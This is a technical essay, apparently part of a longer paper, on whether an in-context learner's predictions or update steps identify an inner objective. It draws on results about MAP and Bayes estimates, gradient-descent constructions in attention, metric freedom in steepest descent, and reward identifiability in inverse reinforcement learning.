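For k = 2, the corresponding density peaks near ±0.96 instead of at 0. No single penalty added to the summed squared errors gives the posterior mean for both one and two examples, even though the prior on w is the same. Gribonval and Nikolova's theorem holds the noise variance fixed, and a second example effectively halves that variance.

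### MAP estimates that are Bayes estimates for another cost

The exchange also works in the other direction. The MAP estimate is often a proper Bayes estimate, the minimiser of an expected cost over the posterior, under the same prior that defines it. Gribonval and Nikolova credit the result to Burger and colleagues. Take a linear model y = Xw + noise with white Gaussian noise of variance 1, and a prior proportional to exp(−φ), where φ is differentiable and convex and the quantity h(v) = ½‖Xv‖² + φ(v) grows at least linearly at infinity. The MAP estimate a then minimises the posterior average of

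½‖X(w − a)‖² + D_φ(a, w).

This loss is the Bregman divergence of h with the estimate as its first argument, so the estimate a that minimizes its posterior mean satisfies ∇h(a) = E[∇h(w)]. The gradient of the log posterior density averages to zero over the posterior because the density vanishes at infinity, so E[∇h(w)] = Xᵀy. The same gradient is zero at the posterior's peak, so the MAP estimate also satisfies ∇h(a) = Xᵀy.

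For a single example with input 1 and label y = 2, and the penalty φ(v) = v⁴/4, the MAP estimate solves a + a³ = 2, so it is 1, while the posterior mean is about 0.81. An observer who saw only the answer 1 could describe it as the most probable value or as the estimate with the lowest expected loss.

The cost depends on both the prior, through φ, and the inputs in the context, through X. Gribonval and Nikolova find this unsatisfactory because it makes the objective depend on beliefs about the data. For an in-context learner, the decision loss would change whenever the inputs did. An observer who requires one decision loss for all contexts can therefore reject many of these costs.

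### Noise for which the penalty may not exist

When the noise isn't Gaussian, the posterior mean may not be the minimiser of squared error plus a penalty. In one dimension, adding t to y changes the squared-error objective by −tv plus a constant, which favours larger v when t is positive. The minimiser therefore can't fall as y rises, whatever the penalty. Gribonval and Nikolova show that a function of one variable solves such a problem for some penalty if and only if it never decreases.

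Consider additive noise with a continuous density that is positive everywhere. They prove that the posterior mean has a penalised least-squares description for every prior if and only if the noise is log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of its density never curves upwards. Gaussian and Laplace noise qualify. Cauchy noise, with density proportional to 1/(1 + z²), has tails too heavy to qualify. If w is again +1 or −1 with equal probability, Cauchy noise gives the posterior mean

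2y/(y² + 2),

which is about 0.67 for y = 1 but only 0.55 for y = 3. A very large label is nearly as likely under −1 as under +1, so it provides little evidence. No penalty can make squared error behave this way.

The conditions are stricter in two or more dimensions. With independent Laplace noise in each coordinate, a penalty exists whenever the prior treats the coordinates as independent, but not for some other priors. Among centred additive noise models with suitably smooth densities, only white Gaussian noise guarantees a penalty for every prior. Correlated Gaussian noise needs a data-fit term that weights the errors to account for the correlations. Gribonval and Nikolova cite an earlier proof that covers this case and also linear models such as regression.

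### When the prior can be recovered

Now suppose the observer knows that the decision loss is ordinary squared error and that the noise is Gaussian with a known variance σ². The predictor then determines the prior. The first step is Tweedie's formula, which Polson and Sun (2017), in *Bayesian l0 Regularized Least Squares*, take from Efron's work of 2011:

f(y) = y + σ² (d/dy) log m(y).

Here m(y) is the marginal density of the label, which is the Gaussian noise density averaged over the prior on w. The formula follows from differentiating this average. The derivative of the Gaussian density with respect to y is the density times (w − y)/σ², so m′(y) = m(y)(f(y) − y)/σ².

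An observer who knows f can integrate (f(y) − y)/σ² to get log m up to a constant, and the constant follows because m must integrate to 1. For the predictor tanh(y) with σ² = 1,

∫ (tanh(y) − y) dy = log cosh(y) − y²/2 + constant,

so m(y) is proportional to cosh(y) exp(−y²/2). Expanding the cosh shows that this is an equal mixture of two unit Gaussians centred on +1 and −1.

The second step, deconvolution, removes the noise. The Fourier transform of m is the transform of the prior times the transform of the noise. A Gaussian's transform, exp(−σ²t²/2), is never zero, so we can divide by it, and m determines the prior uniquely. In the example, the transform of m is cos(t) exp(−t²/2). Dividing by exp(−t²/2) leaves cos(t), the transform of a prior with probability 1/2 on each of ±1.

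Identifying the prior from these predictions requires knowing the noise variance. Suppose σ² were 1/2 instead, and the prior put probabilities proportional to 2, e and e on w = 0, 1 and −1 (about 0.27, 0.37 and 0.37). The posterior mean from one example at input 1 is again exactly tanh(y), so the same predictions are compatible with a prior that rules out 0 and one that doesn't. A second example at input 1 separates them. If both labels are 0.5, the prior on ±1 with unit noise gives 0.76 and the three-point prior gives 0.56. No number of examples would separate the Gaussian priors of ridge regression in this way.

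Deconvolution also requires great precision. With σ² = 1, a ripple in the prior proportional to cos(5w) appears in m at exp(−25/2), or about 1/268,000, of its original size. The prior is formally identifiable, but small errors in the network's predictions would obscure its finer details.

Polson and Sun extend Tweedie's formula to linear regression. Their estimate is the weighted least-squares solution plus a correction from the gradient of log m, and it requires at least as many examples as dimensions. A step in their proof does without that condition. For noise with covariance Σ, it gives

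E[Xw | y] = y + Σ ∇ log m(y),

so the predictions at the context's own inputs determine the gradient. With a one-example context, the observer would query the network at the input already shown, vary the label, and so recover the distribution of xᵀw. Repeating this for every direction of x would determine the full prior on w, because a distribution is determined by all its one-dimensional projections. This assumes that the network computes exact posterior means under one fixed prior.

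Polson and Sun also show how to obtain the penalty φ from m. So with squared loss and fixed noise, the predictor determines the prior in the posterior-mean description. It also determines the penalty in the one-example penalised description, up to a constant, at the values the predictor takes. But we can't tell from the predictions which description the network uses, if either.

### Whether artificial penalties should count

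The tanh penalty is arguably not a serious candidate, because it was derived by working backwards from the predictor and nobody proposed it as something worth minimising. Gribonval and Nikolova acknowledge that their theorems prove that a penalty exists but don't offer a practical way to use it. Still, the result has more content than the remark that every predictor minimises its own squared distance from a guess, because the result fails for Cauchy noise.

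The case for excluding such penalties depends on what "artificial" means. If a penalty must express a belief about w, many ordinary penalties would be excluded too. *Sparsity and the Bayesian Perspective* describes a dispute over using a lasso-type penalty to fill gaps in maps of the cosmic microwave background. Cosmologists objected that the penalty amounted to a Laplace prior, which contradicts the standard Gaussian theory. The reply was that the penalty favours solutions with few large coefficients, and that using it requires no claim about how the coefficients arose. In compressed sensing, which reconstructs a signal from fewer measurements than unknowns, the same penalty can exactly recover a signal whose coefficients are mostly zero, although a Laplace prior would never produce such a signal.

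Interpreting the lasso as the MAP estimate under a Laplace prior can also mislead when that prior is correct. Gribonval and Nikolova cite work on signals whose coefficients follow a Laplace distribution, where the lasso did worse than ridge regression when there were few measurements and little noise.

Requiring the penalty to be the negative log of the true prior would rule out the right predictions in the tanh example, where w = ±1. That penalty is the same at both permitted values and infinite everywhere else, so the MAP estimate is always +1 or −1. A network trained to minimise squared error should output tanh(y), which a MAP estimate can match only with a different penalty. The requirement also assumes that the network computes a MAP estimate, which is part of what the observer wanted to find out.

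If "artificial" means complicated, the answer depends on how we write the objective. Adding the squared-error term to the tanh penalty cancels the v² terms and leaves, up to a constant,

v artanh(v) + ½ log(1 − v²) − vy.

This equals, up to another constant, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a distribution on ±1 with mean v and the true posterior. The divergence is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, and a network could plausibly minimise it by adjusting an approximate posterior until it fits the true one. In this form, the seemingly contrived penalty is part of a familiar method of Bayesian inference. Ranking candidates by simplicity, an idea also found in inverse reinforcement learning, therefore requires deciding which of these forms to measure.

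Requiring the same objective to work for contexts of every length is easier to defend, because we can test it. If the objective must be summed squared error plus a fixed penalty, no objective fits the tanh predictor, since its penalty changes between one example and two. The network could still have an inner objective, because the divergence from the posterior works for any number of examples once vy is replaced by v(y₁ + … + yₖ).

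## Why an update rule does not fix the loss it descends

So far the observer has seen only predictions. Suppose the observer could also see how the network reaches them, through a sequence of estimates v₀, v₁, v₂, … of the task's weight vector and an update rule that turns each estimate into the next. Even if every step lowers the squared error on the context, squared error need not be the inner objective, because the same steps also lower many other functions. Which of these functions they descend most steeply depends on how we measure the distance between two estimates.

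### One gradient step in one layer of attention

Attention moves information between the elements of a transformer's prompt. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value from each element. It then adds to each element a sum of all the values, weighted by how well their keys match that element's query. Standard attention uses a softmax to make the weights positive and sum to one. Linear attention omits the softmax and uses the inner products of keys and queries directly as the weights.

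Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, wrote down weights with which one layer of linear attention takes one step of gradient descent. Each prompt element joins an input to its label, eᵢ = (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the new input comes last as (x′, 0). Keys and queries copy the input, so the match between example i and element j is xᵢᵀxⱼ. The value of example i is (0, v₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ), which holds the error of the starting estimate v₀. If the layer scales its output by η, it adds to the label entry of element j

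η Σᵢ (v₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢᵀxⱼ = −Δvᵀxⱼ, with Δv = −η Σᵢ (v₀ᵀxᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

Here Δv is exactly one gradient step of size η on half the summed squared error, ½ Σᵢ (yᵢ − vᵀxᵢ)². Starting from v₀ = 0 and flipping the sign of the last label entry gives the prediction

ŷ = η Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢᵀx′).

For the context with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 1 and 3, a step size of 1/10 gives a prediction of 0.1 × (1×1 + 3×2) = 0.7 at x′ = 1.

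The formula is also a sum of the labels, each weighted in proportion to the similarity between its input and the new one. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that this is a form of kernel smoothing, an older method that needs neither a weight vector nor a loss. They consider the smoothing view limited because it describes a single layer, and further layers can take further steps. The first layer replaces the labels 1 and 3 with the remaining errors, 0.3 and 1.6. A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.1 × (0.3×1 + 1.6×2) = 0.35, as a second gradient step would. However, applying a smoother again to its own errors would give the same numbers.

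*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, for linear regression data, a single layer of linear attention minimises the training loss by implementing one gradient step on a linear model. But even if we accept that the layer takes a plain gradient step, we don't know which loss it descends, because many losses have the same gradient at zero. Adding a ridge penalty doesn't change the step, since the gradient of ‖v‖² is zero at v = 0. The linear loss −Σᵢ yᵢvᵀxᵢ also gives the same step, although it has no minimum.

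The ambiguity extends to classification. *Softmax > Linear* (Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh, 2025) shows that the same sum is one gradient step from zero weights on cross-entropy, the usual loss for predicting a class. Each label is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. At zero weights, the model gives each of the C classes probability 1/C, so each example contributes its label minus 1/C to the step. The 1/C terms shift the scores of all classes by the same amount, which doesn't change the predicted probabilities.

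We can also treat the layer's output as the exact minimum of another objective,

‖v‖²/η − 2 Σᵢ yᵢ vᵀxᵢ,

whose gradient is zero at v = η Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. In the example this is 10v² − 14v, with its minimum at 0.7. The penalty is the same for contexts of every length, so this candidate passes the consistency test that the penalty for tanh(y) failed. We can therefore say either that the layer has gone halfway to the least-squares slope of 7/5 or that it has arrived at its goal.

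A second step would distinguish some of these candidates. With the same step size, the second estimate is 1.05 for squared error, 0.98 for squared error with a ridge penalty of strength 1, and 1.4 for the linear loss. But this test only works if the observer knows the step size, because the linear loss would also give 1.05 if the second layer used half the step size.

### Preconditioned steps

A step size is the simplest kind of preconditioner, a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, studied inputs that vary more in some directions than in others. They proved that the best single layer of linear attention then takes one preconditioned step. If the context has n examples and the inputs have variances s₁, …, s_d along their principal directions, the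 optimal preconditioner multiplies the gradient of half the average squared error in direction i by

1 / ( ((n + 1)/n) sᵢ + (1/n) Σⱼ sⱼ ).

For variances 1 and 4 and ten examples, the factors are about 0.63 and 0.20. As n grows, they approach the inverse variances, 1 and 1/4. So the layer takes longer steps in directions where the inputs vary less, and the last term of the formula shortens its steps when there are few examples.

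Ahn and colleagues also show that L layers of a restricted form take L such steps. Each layer has its own preconditioner, which is fixed in its weights and so is the same for every context. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* that for a looped transformer, which applies one layer repeatedly, the best preconditioner is close to the inverse covariance of the inputs when the context is long enough.

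An observer could attribute the preconditioner to the data instead. The first step from zero with preconditioner A is A Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, up to the step size. A plain gradient step, also from zero, gives the same vector if we replace every input xᵢ in the squared error with Axᵢ.

Something similar happens in deeper networks. Von Oswald and colleagues found that plain gradient descent no longer matched the trained network, but a variant they call GD++ did. In GD++, each layer also multiplies the inputs by I − γXᵀX, with γ tuned. We can describe the next step as a plain gradient step on the transformed inputs, or as a step on the original squared error with preconditioner η(I − γXᵀX)². If XᵀX has eigenvalues 1 and 4 and γ = 0.1, the transformed inputs give eigenvalues of 0.81 and 1.44, which are closer together, so a single step size suits both directions better. The predictions are the same whether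 we say that the loss changed or that the preconditioner did.

### A metric for every improving step

Steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers a loss most per unit of distance, so the direction depends on how distance is measured. Under a metric M, a symmetric positive definite matrix, a step g has length √(gᵀMg). If p is the negative gradient of a loss ℓ at the current estimate, a small step g lowers ℓ by pᵀg to first order. Among steps of a fixed small length, the one that lowers ℓ most satisfies Mg ∝ p, so steepest descent moves along M⁻¹p. The preconditioner is M⁻¹, and M = I gives ordinary gradient descent.

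Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, start from the step instead. They prove that if g lowers ℓ to first order, so that pᵀg > 0, then some metric satisfies Mg = p and makes g a steepest-descent step on ℓ. ("Natural gradient" is a name for the gradient multiplied by the inverse of a metric.) To construct M in D dimensions, choose vectors u₁, …, u_{D−1} that span the directions perpendicular to g, and set

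M = ppᵀ/(pᵀg) + Σᵢ uᵢuᵢᵀ.

Multiplying by g removes every uᵢ term and leaves p(pᵀg)/(pᵀg) = p. The matrix is symmetric, and for any vector z,

zᵀMz = (zᵀp)²/(pᵀg) + Σᵢ (zᵀuᵢ)².

This is zero only if z is perpendicular to p and to every uᵢ. Being perpendicular to every uᵢ makes z a multiple of g, and since pᵀg > 0, the only multiple of g perpendicular to p is z = 0. So M is positive definite. Conversely, if M is positive definite and Mg = p, then pᵀg = gᵀMg > 0.

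Shoji and colleagues credit this class of metrics to earlier work on dynamical systems, and add a proof that every valid metric has this form. Even after we fix the step and the loss, the choice of the uᵢ gives the metric D(D − 1)/2 free parameters, or 190 for regression in 20 dimensions.

Take the step g = (1, 0) in two dimensions, and two losses with negative gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1). With u = (0, 1), the construction gives one metric for each loss:

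| Negative gradient p | Metric M (rows) | Check: Mg |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1), (1, 2) | (1, 1) |
| (1, −1) | (1, −1), (−1, 2) | (1, −1) |

Increasing the second coordinate lowers the first loss and raises the second loss, yet the same step g is steepest descent on both, each in its own metric. In the first metric, g has length 1 and lowers the first loss by 1 per unit of length. The step (1, 1), which is steepest in ordinary distance, has length √5 in that metric and lowers the first loss by 2, or about 0.89 per unit.

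The step is also consistent with negative gradients of (1, 100) and (1, −100). It rules out only losses whose negative gradient makes an angle of 90 degrees or more with it.

One might object that such losses need a very distorted metric. Shoji and colleagues measure the distortion by the condition number, the ratio of a metric's largest to its smallest eigenvalue. If ψ is the angle between g and p, the smallest possible condition number is

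(1 + |sin ψ|)/(1 − |sin ψ|).

For the step (1, 0), the condition number is about 5.8 when the negative gradient is (1, 1) and about 40,000 when it is (1, 100). Its inverse is a natural measure of how similar a step is to a negative gradient. An observer could prefer the losses that need the least distortion, but this ranking depends on the units. If we measure the second coordinate in units a hundredth as large, the negative gradient (1, 100) becomes (1, 1), the step stays at (1, 0), and the condition number falls from 40,000 to 5.8.

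The theorem applies to finite steps as well as infinitesimal ones if the loss is convex, as squared error is with or without a ridge penalty. A convex function lies on or above its tangents, so a step that lowers it must have pᵀg > 0. For other smooth losses, the step must be small enough. Shoji and colleagues also allow updates that sometimes raise the loss, as long as it is lower after a fixed number of steps. They replace the loss with its average over that many steps, which falls at every step. They name in-context learning as one application, with a network's layers as the time steps.

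### What a fixed metric settles

Now suppose the observer knows that M = I and knows the update g(v) at every estimate v in some region, for one fixed context. Suppose also that g is smooth and that the region is simply connected, meaning that any loop in it can be shrunk to a point without leaving it. Then g is the negative gradient of a loss if and only if its Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives ∂gᵢ/∂vⱼ, is symmetric everywhere in the region.

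Symmetry is necessary because ∂gᵢ/∂vⱼ and ∂gⱼ/∂vᵢ would both be the same second derivative of −ℓ. It is sufficient because it makes the integral of g from one point to another independent of the path, so we can define

ℓ(v) = ℓ(v₀) − ∫ g · dv, integrating from v₀ to v.

Two losses with the same gradient can differ only by a constant, so the update field determines the loss up to a constant when the metric is fixed.

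Plain descent on squared error passes the test because its Jacobian, −XᵀX times the step size, is symmetric. Preconditioned descent usually fails. If XᵀX has rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the preconditioner A is diagonal with entries 1 and 2, and the step size is 1, the Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−2, −4). This matrix is not symmetric, so the update is not plain gradient descent on any loss. An observer who knows A can multiply the update by A⁻¹, and the result passes the test. Surace, Pfister and colleagues (2018) note in *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* that a systematic check of this kind exists for any known metric.

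Surace and colleagues argue that the choice M = I is not neutral. Their analogy is a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line on a map at right angles to the contour lines. On a sheared map, the same rule gives a different route. An update rule that follows the partial derivatives likewise depends on the coordinates. In the running example, suppose we measure the inputs in units half as large, so that 1 and 2 become 2 and 4 and the new input becomes 2. One plain gradient step from zero with η = 1/10 now predicts 2.8 instead of 0.7, whereas least squares predicts 7/5 in either unit.

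Surace and colleagues describe a case from neuroscience where this mattered. In a 2007 model, the rule for how neurons adjust their responses comes from plain gradient descent on a cost. A 2013 paper used the same cost with the Fisher information metric, which measures distance between probability distributions, and predicted different dynamics.

The symmetry test also needs more data than a forward pass provides. For each context, a network with k steps visits only its starting point and k further estimates. If these are all different, we can find a smooth loss with any gradients we choose at those points. Plain gradient descent (M = I) on some loss therefore fits any single path of this kind. To recover the loss, an observer would have to vary the estimate while keeping the context fixed, or assume that the loss has the same form in every context.

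### Early stopping and ridge regression

An observer who knows that the steps are plain gradient steps on squared error still has to decide whether the final estimate minimises any loss. Stopping gradient descent early leaves the estimate closer to zero than the least-squares solution, as a ridge penalty does.

Let s be an eigenvalue of XᵀX. Each step multiplies the distance to the least-squares solution in that direction by 1 − ηs. Starting from zero, k steps therefore give the least-squares coefficient times

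1 − (1 − ηs)ᵏ,

while ridge regression gives the same coefficient times s/(s + λ).

For a context with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) and labels 1 and 2, XᵀX has eigenvalues 1 and 4, and the least-squares solution is (1, 1). With η = 0.2, the first step reaches (0.2, 0.8) and the second reaches (0.36, 0.96).

| Direction | Factor after two steps | Penalty strength λ that gives the same factor |
|---|---|---|
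| s = 1 | 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 | 1.78 |
| s = 4 | 1 − 0.2² = 0.96 | 0.17 |

No single λ fits both. A ridge penalty with λ = 1.78 would give (0.36, 0.69), which shrinks the second coefficient far too much.

A Gaussian prior with a different variance in each direction does fit. If the noise variance is 1, the prior variances must be 1/1.78 and 1/0.17, or about 0.56 and 6. But this prior changes with the inputs in the context, which a genuine prior would not do. In the one-dimensional running example, two steps with η = 0.1 match ridge regression with λ = 1.67 when the context contains both examples, and with λ = 4.26 when it contains only the first.

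No Gaussian prior fits when ηs lies between 1 and 2 and the number of steps is odd, because the estimate then goes beyond the least-squares solution. For example, with η = 0.2 and s = 6, one step gives 1.2 times the least-squares solution, which would require a penalty strength of −1.

After a single step, the matching strength in each direction is 1/η − s, so the full penalty is vᵀ(I/η − XᵀX)v. Adding this penalty to the squared error cancels the XᵀX terms and leaves the earlier objective, ‖v‖²/η − 2Σᵢ yᵢvᵀxᵢ, up to a constant. The penalty depends on the context only if we require the data-fit term to be squared error.

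### The context as a change of weights

Gradient descent on a temporary weight vector requires special weights in the attention layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a result that holds for any weights. They consider an attention layer followed by a feedforward network, which processes each element separately and whose first operation is multiplication by a matrix W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the new input alone, and a_D its output when the context D is also present. If a isn't zero, define

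ΔW = W(a_D − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖².

Then (W + ΔW)a = Wa + W(a_D − a) = Wa_D. The network with weights W + ΔW and no context therefore gives exactly the same output as the original network with the context.

Take W = (2, 3), a = (1, 0) and a_D = (1, 1). The first operation gives 5 with the context, where W is applied to a_D, and 2 without it, where W is applied to a. The formula gives ΔW = (3, 0), so the new weights (5, 3) applied to a also give 5. Any other weights whose first entry is 5, such as (5, 7), would give the same result. Dherin and colleagues choose the change with the smallest sum of squared entries, which is unique. In a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression, the output with the context and the original weights matched the output without the context and with the changed weights to about one part in a million. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context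 Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the result to every position in the prompt, every block of the network and more realistic blocks with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling of activations.

If we add the context's elements one at a time, the weight changes form a sequence, and Dherin and colleagues write each one as a gradient step. They also concede that this form follows from algebra alone. Any sequence Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + Gᵢ is gradient descent with step size h on the linear losses

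ℓᵢ(W) = −trace(GᵢᵀW)/h,

because the gradient of ℓᵢ is −Gᵢ/h. A new loss appears at every step, and none of them has a minimum unless Gᵢ is zero.

The rewriting holds for an untrained network with random weights, and it would hold for one trained to give the worst possible predictions. It therefore can't show that a network has an inner objective, let alone which one. The weight change ΔW also depends on the new input, through a. Someone who fits a regression learns one slope from the context and uses it for every new input, whereas here each new input requires its own ΔW. Dherin and colleagues can approximate these changes with a single one, but only by fitting it by least squares to a sample of new inputs.

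Some of their other results depend on what the network has learned. With linear attention and suitable weights, the weight change becomes one gradient step on squared error, much as in the construction by von Oswald and colleagues. In a transformer trained on linear regression, the implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the updates from fine-tuning on the same examples. Close alignment is better evidence for an objective than the identity, because a random network would not be expected to show it. But it is evidence about the loss the experimenters used for fine-tuning, and other losses could have similar gradients.

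### Whether a free metric leaves anything to claim

Shoji and colleagues take their theorem to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. Surace and colleagues draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the same freedom to choose the metric. They argue that unless something constrains this choice, we must doubt whether a theory of gradient descent predicts much.

Which update rules the claim of descent rules out depends on what is allowed to vary. Three update fields in two dimensions, each treated as a continuous flow, illustrate this. The first is the preconditioned field above, whose Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−2, −4). The second, g(v) = (−v₁ − v₂, v₁ − v₂), spirals in towards zero. The third, g(v) = (−v₂, v₁), circles zero forever.

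| What the observer allows | Preconditioned field | Spiral | Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loss, M = I | no | no | no |
| One loss, any constant metric | yes | no | no |
| One loss, a metric that varies with v | yes | yes | no |
| A new loss at every moment | yes | yes | yes |

Steepest descent under a constant metric M can't produce the spiral, because M⁻¹ times a symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and the spiral's Jacobian has eigenvalues −1 ± i. With a varying metric, the spiral is steepest descent on both ½(v₁² + v₂²), which falls at the rate v₁² + v₂², and ½v₁² + v₂², which falls at the rate v₁² − v₁v₂ + 2v₂². No single loss can produce the circle, because it would have to fall all the way round and still return to its starting value.

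Even when the metric can vary freely, the claim of descent still has some content. Descent rules out cycles, and it fixes the points where the loss is flat, because Mg = p means that the gradient is zero exactly where the update is zero. But if a network runs its updates until they stop, the stopping point is the solution that determines its predictions, and the observer already had that solution.

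For a stated loss, the claim is only that each step reduces the loss. This can be false, so it is worth testing, but it does not establish how the network finds its steps. For example, the Sherman–Morrison updates on the running context go from 0 to 1/2 to 7/6 without computing the gradient of the full ridge objective, 6v² − 14v + 10. The negative gradient of this objective is 14 at the first slope and 8 at the second. Dividing these values by the steps, 1/2 and 2/3, gives metrics of 28 and 12. The updates are exact steepest descent on the ridge objective under these metrics, but under metrics of 28 and 13.5 they are also steepest descent on squared error without a penalty, which has its minimum at 7/5.

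Restricting the metric gives the claim more content. A looped transformer of the kind Gatmiry and colleagues studied has to use the same preconditioner at every step and in every context, so a preconditioner that fits thousands of contexts would be hard to dismiss as an artefact of the description. Even then, some freedom remains in the choice of loss. In the context with eigenvalues 1 and 4, two preconditioned steps on ½(1 − v₁)² + ½(1 − v₂)² with preconditioner entries 0.2 and 0.8 are identical to two plain gradient steps of size 0.2 on the squared error.

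No metric can turn an uphill step into a downhill one, because pᵀg must be positive, so the update rule might seem to fix at least the sign of the loss. *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention* (Liu, Elflein et al., 2026) tests this in networks whose designers wrote the inner loss into the architecture. As each layer reads the prompt, it trains a small internal network by gradient descent to map each key to its value.

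When Liu and colleagues added inner steps to trained models, the inner loss fell but the models did worse at their tasks. They count this against the view that the layers work by memorising keys and values. The result is weak evidence by itself, since early stopping could explain it. A model trained with a fixed number of steps may depend on the shrinkage they provide, which extra steps would remove.

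Liu and colleagues' other experiment provides stronger evidence. They retrained the models from scratch with gradient ascent in place of descent, so that every inner step increased the inner loss. Performance hardly changed, with a language model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, going from 16.43 to 16.19 and an image classifier's accuracy from 79.3% to 79.6%. Liu and colleagues explain that training can compensate for the change of sign by reversing the sign of the values. This compensation is exact when the inner loss is minus the inner product of the layer's output and the value, because ascending that loss with the value −v is the same computation as descending it with v. Whether the network is ascending or descending the loss therefore depends on which of these two vectors we call the label.

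## The same problem in inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning means inferring an agent's reward from its behaviour. It has much the same problem as the search for an inner objective, because many rewards explain the same behaviour. Researchers have known this since the late 1990s and have worked out exactly how large the ambiguity is and which further observations reduce it. Some of their theorems also apply to in-context learners, but others depend on assumptions that in-context learners don't satisfy.

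### Rewards that explain the same behaviour

In a Markov decision problem, an agent in state s picks an action a, receives a reward r(s, a), and moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends only on s and a. It tries to maximise the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ and the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. Reinforcement learning looks for a good policy given the reward, while inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the reward from a policy. We can assume that the observer knows the environment and the whole policy, so that any ambiguity about the reward isn't due to a lack of data.

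Suppose an agent moves between two states, A and B, using two actions, stay and switch, which always work. It always goes to B and stays there, and its reward depends only on the state. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Ng and Russell (2000) with a theorem showing that the rewards under which a given policy is optimal are the solutions of a set of linear inequalities. Here the inequalities reduce to R(B) ≥ R(A). The values (0, 1), (0, 100) and (5, 5) for (R(A), R(B)) all satisfy this. A constant reward such as (5, 5) makes every policy optimal, so it fits any behaviour.

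Ng and Russell dealt with the ambiguity by adding a selection rule. Their rule favours rewards under which the observed actions beat the next-best ones by a wide margin, and subtracts a penalty for large rewards. In the example, if rewards must lie between −1 and 1 and the penalty has weight c, the rule maximises

2(R(B) − R(A)) − c(|R(A)| + |R(B)|).

The rule selects the reward (−1, 1) when c is below 2 and (0, 0) when c is above 2. The result depends on c and on the permitted range, neither of which comes from the agent.

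Potential shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Choose any function Φ of the state and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Along a path s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted additions are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) + …,

and everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). All paths from the same starting state therefore gain or lose the same amount, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that shaping preserves the optimal policies in every environment.

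### A reward for every value function

An agent that always takes the best action reveals which action is best but not by how much. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study a more informative kind of agent, which also receives a bonus for randomness, equal to α times the entropy of its action probabilities. This entropy-regularised agent takes every action some of the time and better actions more often:

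π(a|s) = exp( (Q(s, a) − V(s)) / α ).

V(s) is the value of state s, the expected discounted total of future rewards and bonuses. Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)] is the value of taking action a first. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s, a) = α log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

The policy determines only the first term on the right. Cao and colleagues prove that for any function V of the state, the formula gives a reward for which V is the value function and π the optimal policy. Substituting this reward into the definition of Q gives Q = α log π + V. The value function must satisfy V(s) = α log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/α), and the chosen V does because the policy's probabilities sum to 1. The proof also shows that no other function satisfies this equation for the same reward.

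Suppose that the agent in the two-state problem chooses stay or switch with equal probability, with α = 1 and γ = 0.9. Then α log π is log(1/2), or about −0.69, everywhere. Two choices of V give these rewards:

| State and action | V(A) = 0, V(B) = 0 | V(A) = 0, V(B) = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| A, stay | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| A, switch | −0.69 | −9.69 |
| B, stay | −0.69 | 0.31 |
| B, switch | −0.69 | 9.31 |

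Under the constant reward on the left, every action is equally good. Under the uneven reward on the right, being in B is worth 10 more than being in A, but moving from A to B gives 9 less reward than staying in A, which cancels the discounted advantage of being in B (0.9 × 10). Moving from B to A gives 9 more than staying in B, which cancels the loss of that advantage. The uniform policy is therefore optimal under both rewards, and potential shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = −10 turns the constant reward into the uneven one.

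With n states and k actions there are nk rewards, but the policy gives only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, so n numbers remain undetermined. The example has two such numbers. One is trivial, since raising V by c in both states only adds 0.1c to every reward. The other is the difference in value between A and B.

### Observing the agent under other conditions

Now suppose the same agent has a discount factor of 0.5. The constant reward still makes the uniform policy optimal. Under the uneven reward, B is still worth 10 more than A, but the discounted difference is only 5, while switching from A still earns 9 less reward than staying. The agent therefore stays in A with probability 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or about 98%, and leaves B with the same probability.

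If the agent behaves uniformly at both discount factors, its reward must be constant. Let d be the value of B minus the value of A at γ = 0.9, and d′ the same difference at γ = 0.5. By the formula, the reward for staying in A minus the reward for switching equals 0.9d and also 0.5d′. The reward for staying in B minus the reward for staying in A equals 0.1d and also 0.5d′. So 0.9d = 0.5d′ = 0.1d, which is true only if d and d′ are zero.

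Cao and colleagues generalise this to two agents with the same reward but different discount factors or transition probabilities. The two policies identify the reward up to a constant if the two problems are "value-distinguishing". This means that V(s) − γE[V(s′)] in one problem can equal its counterpart in the other for every state and action only if at least one of the two value functions is constant.

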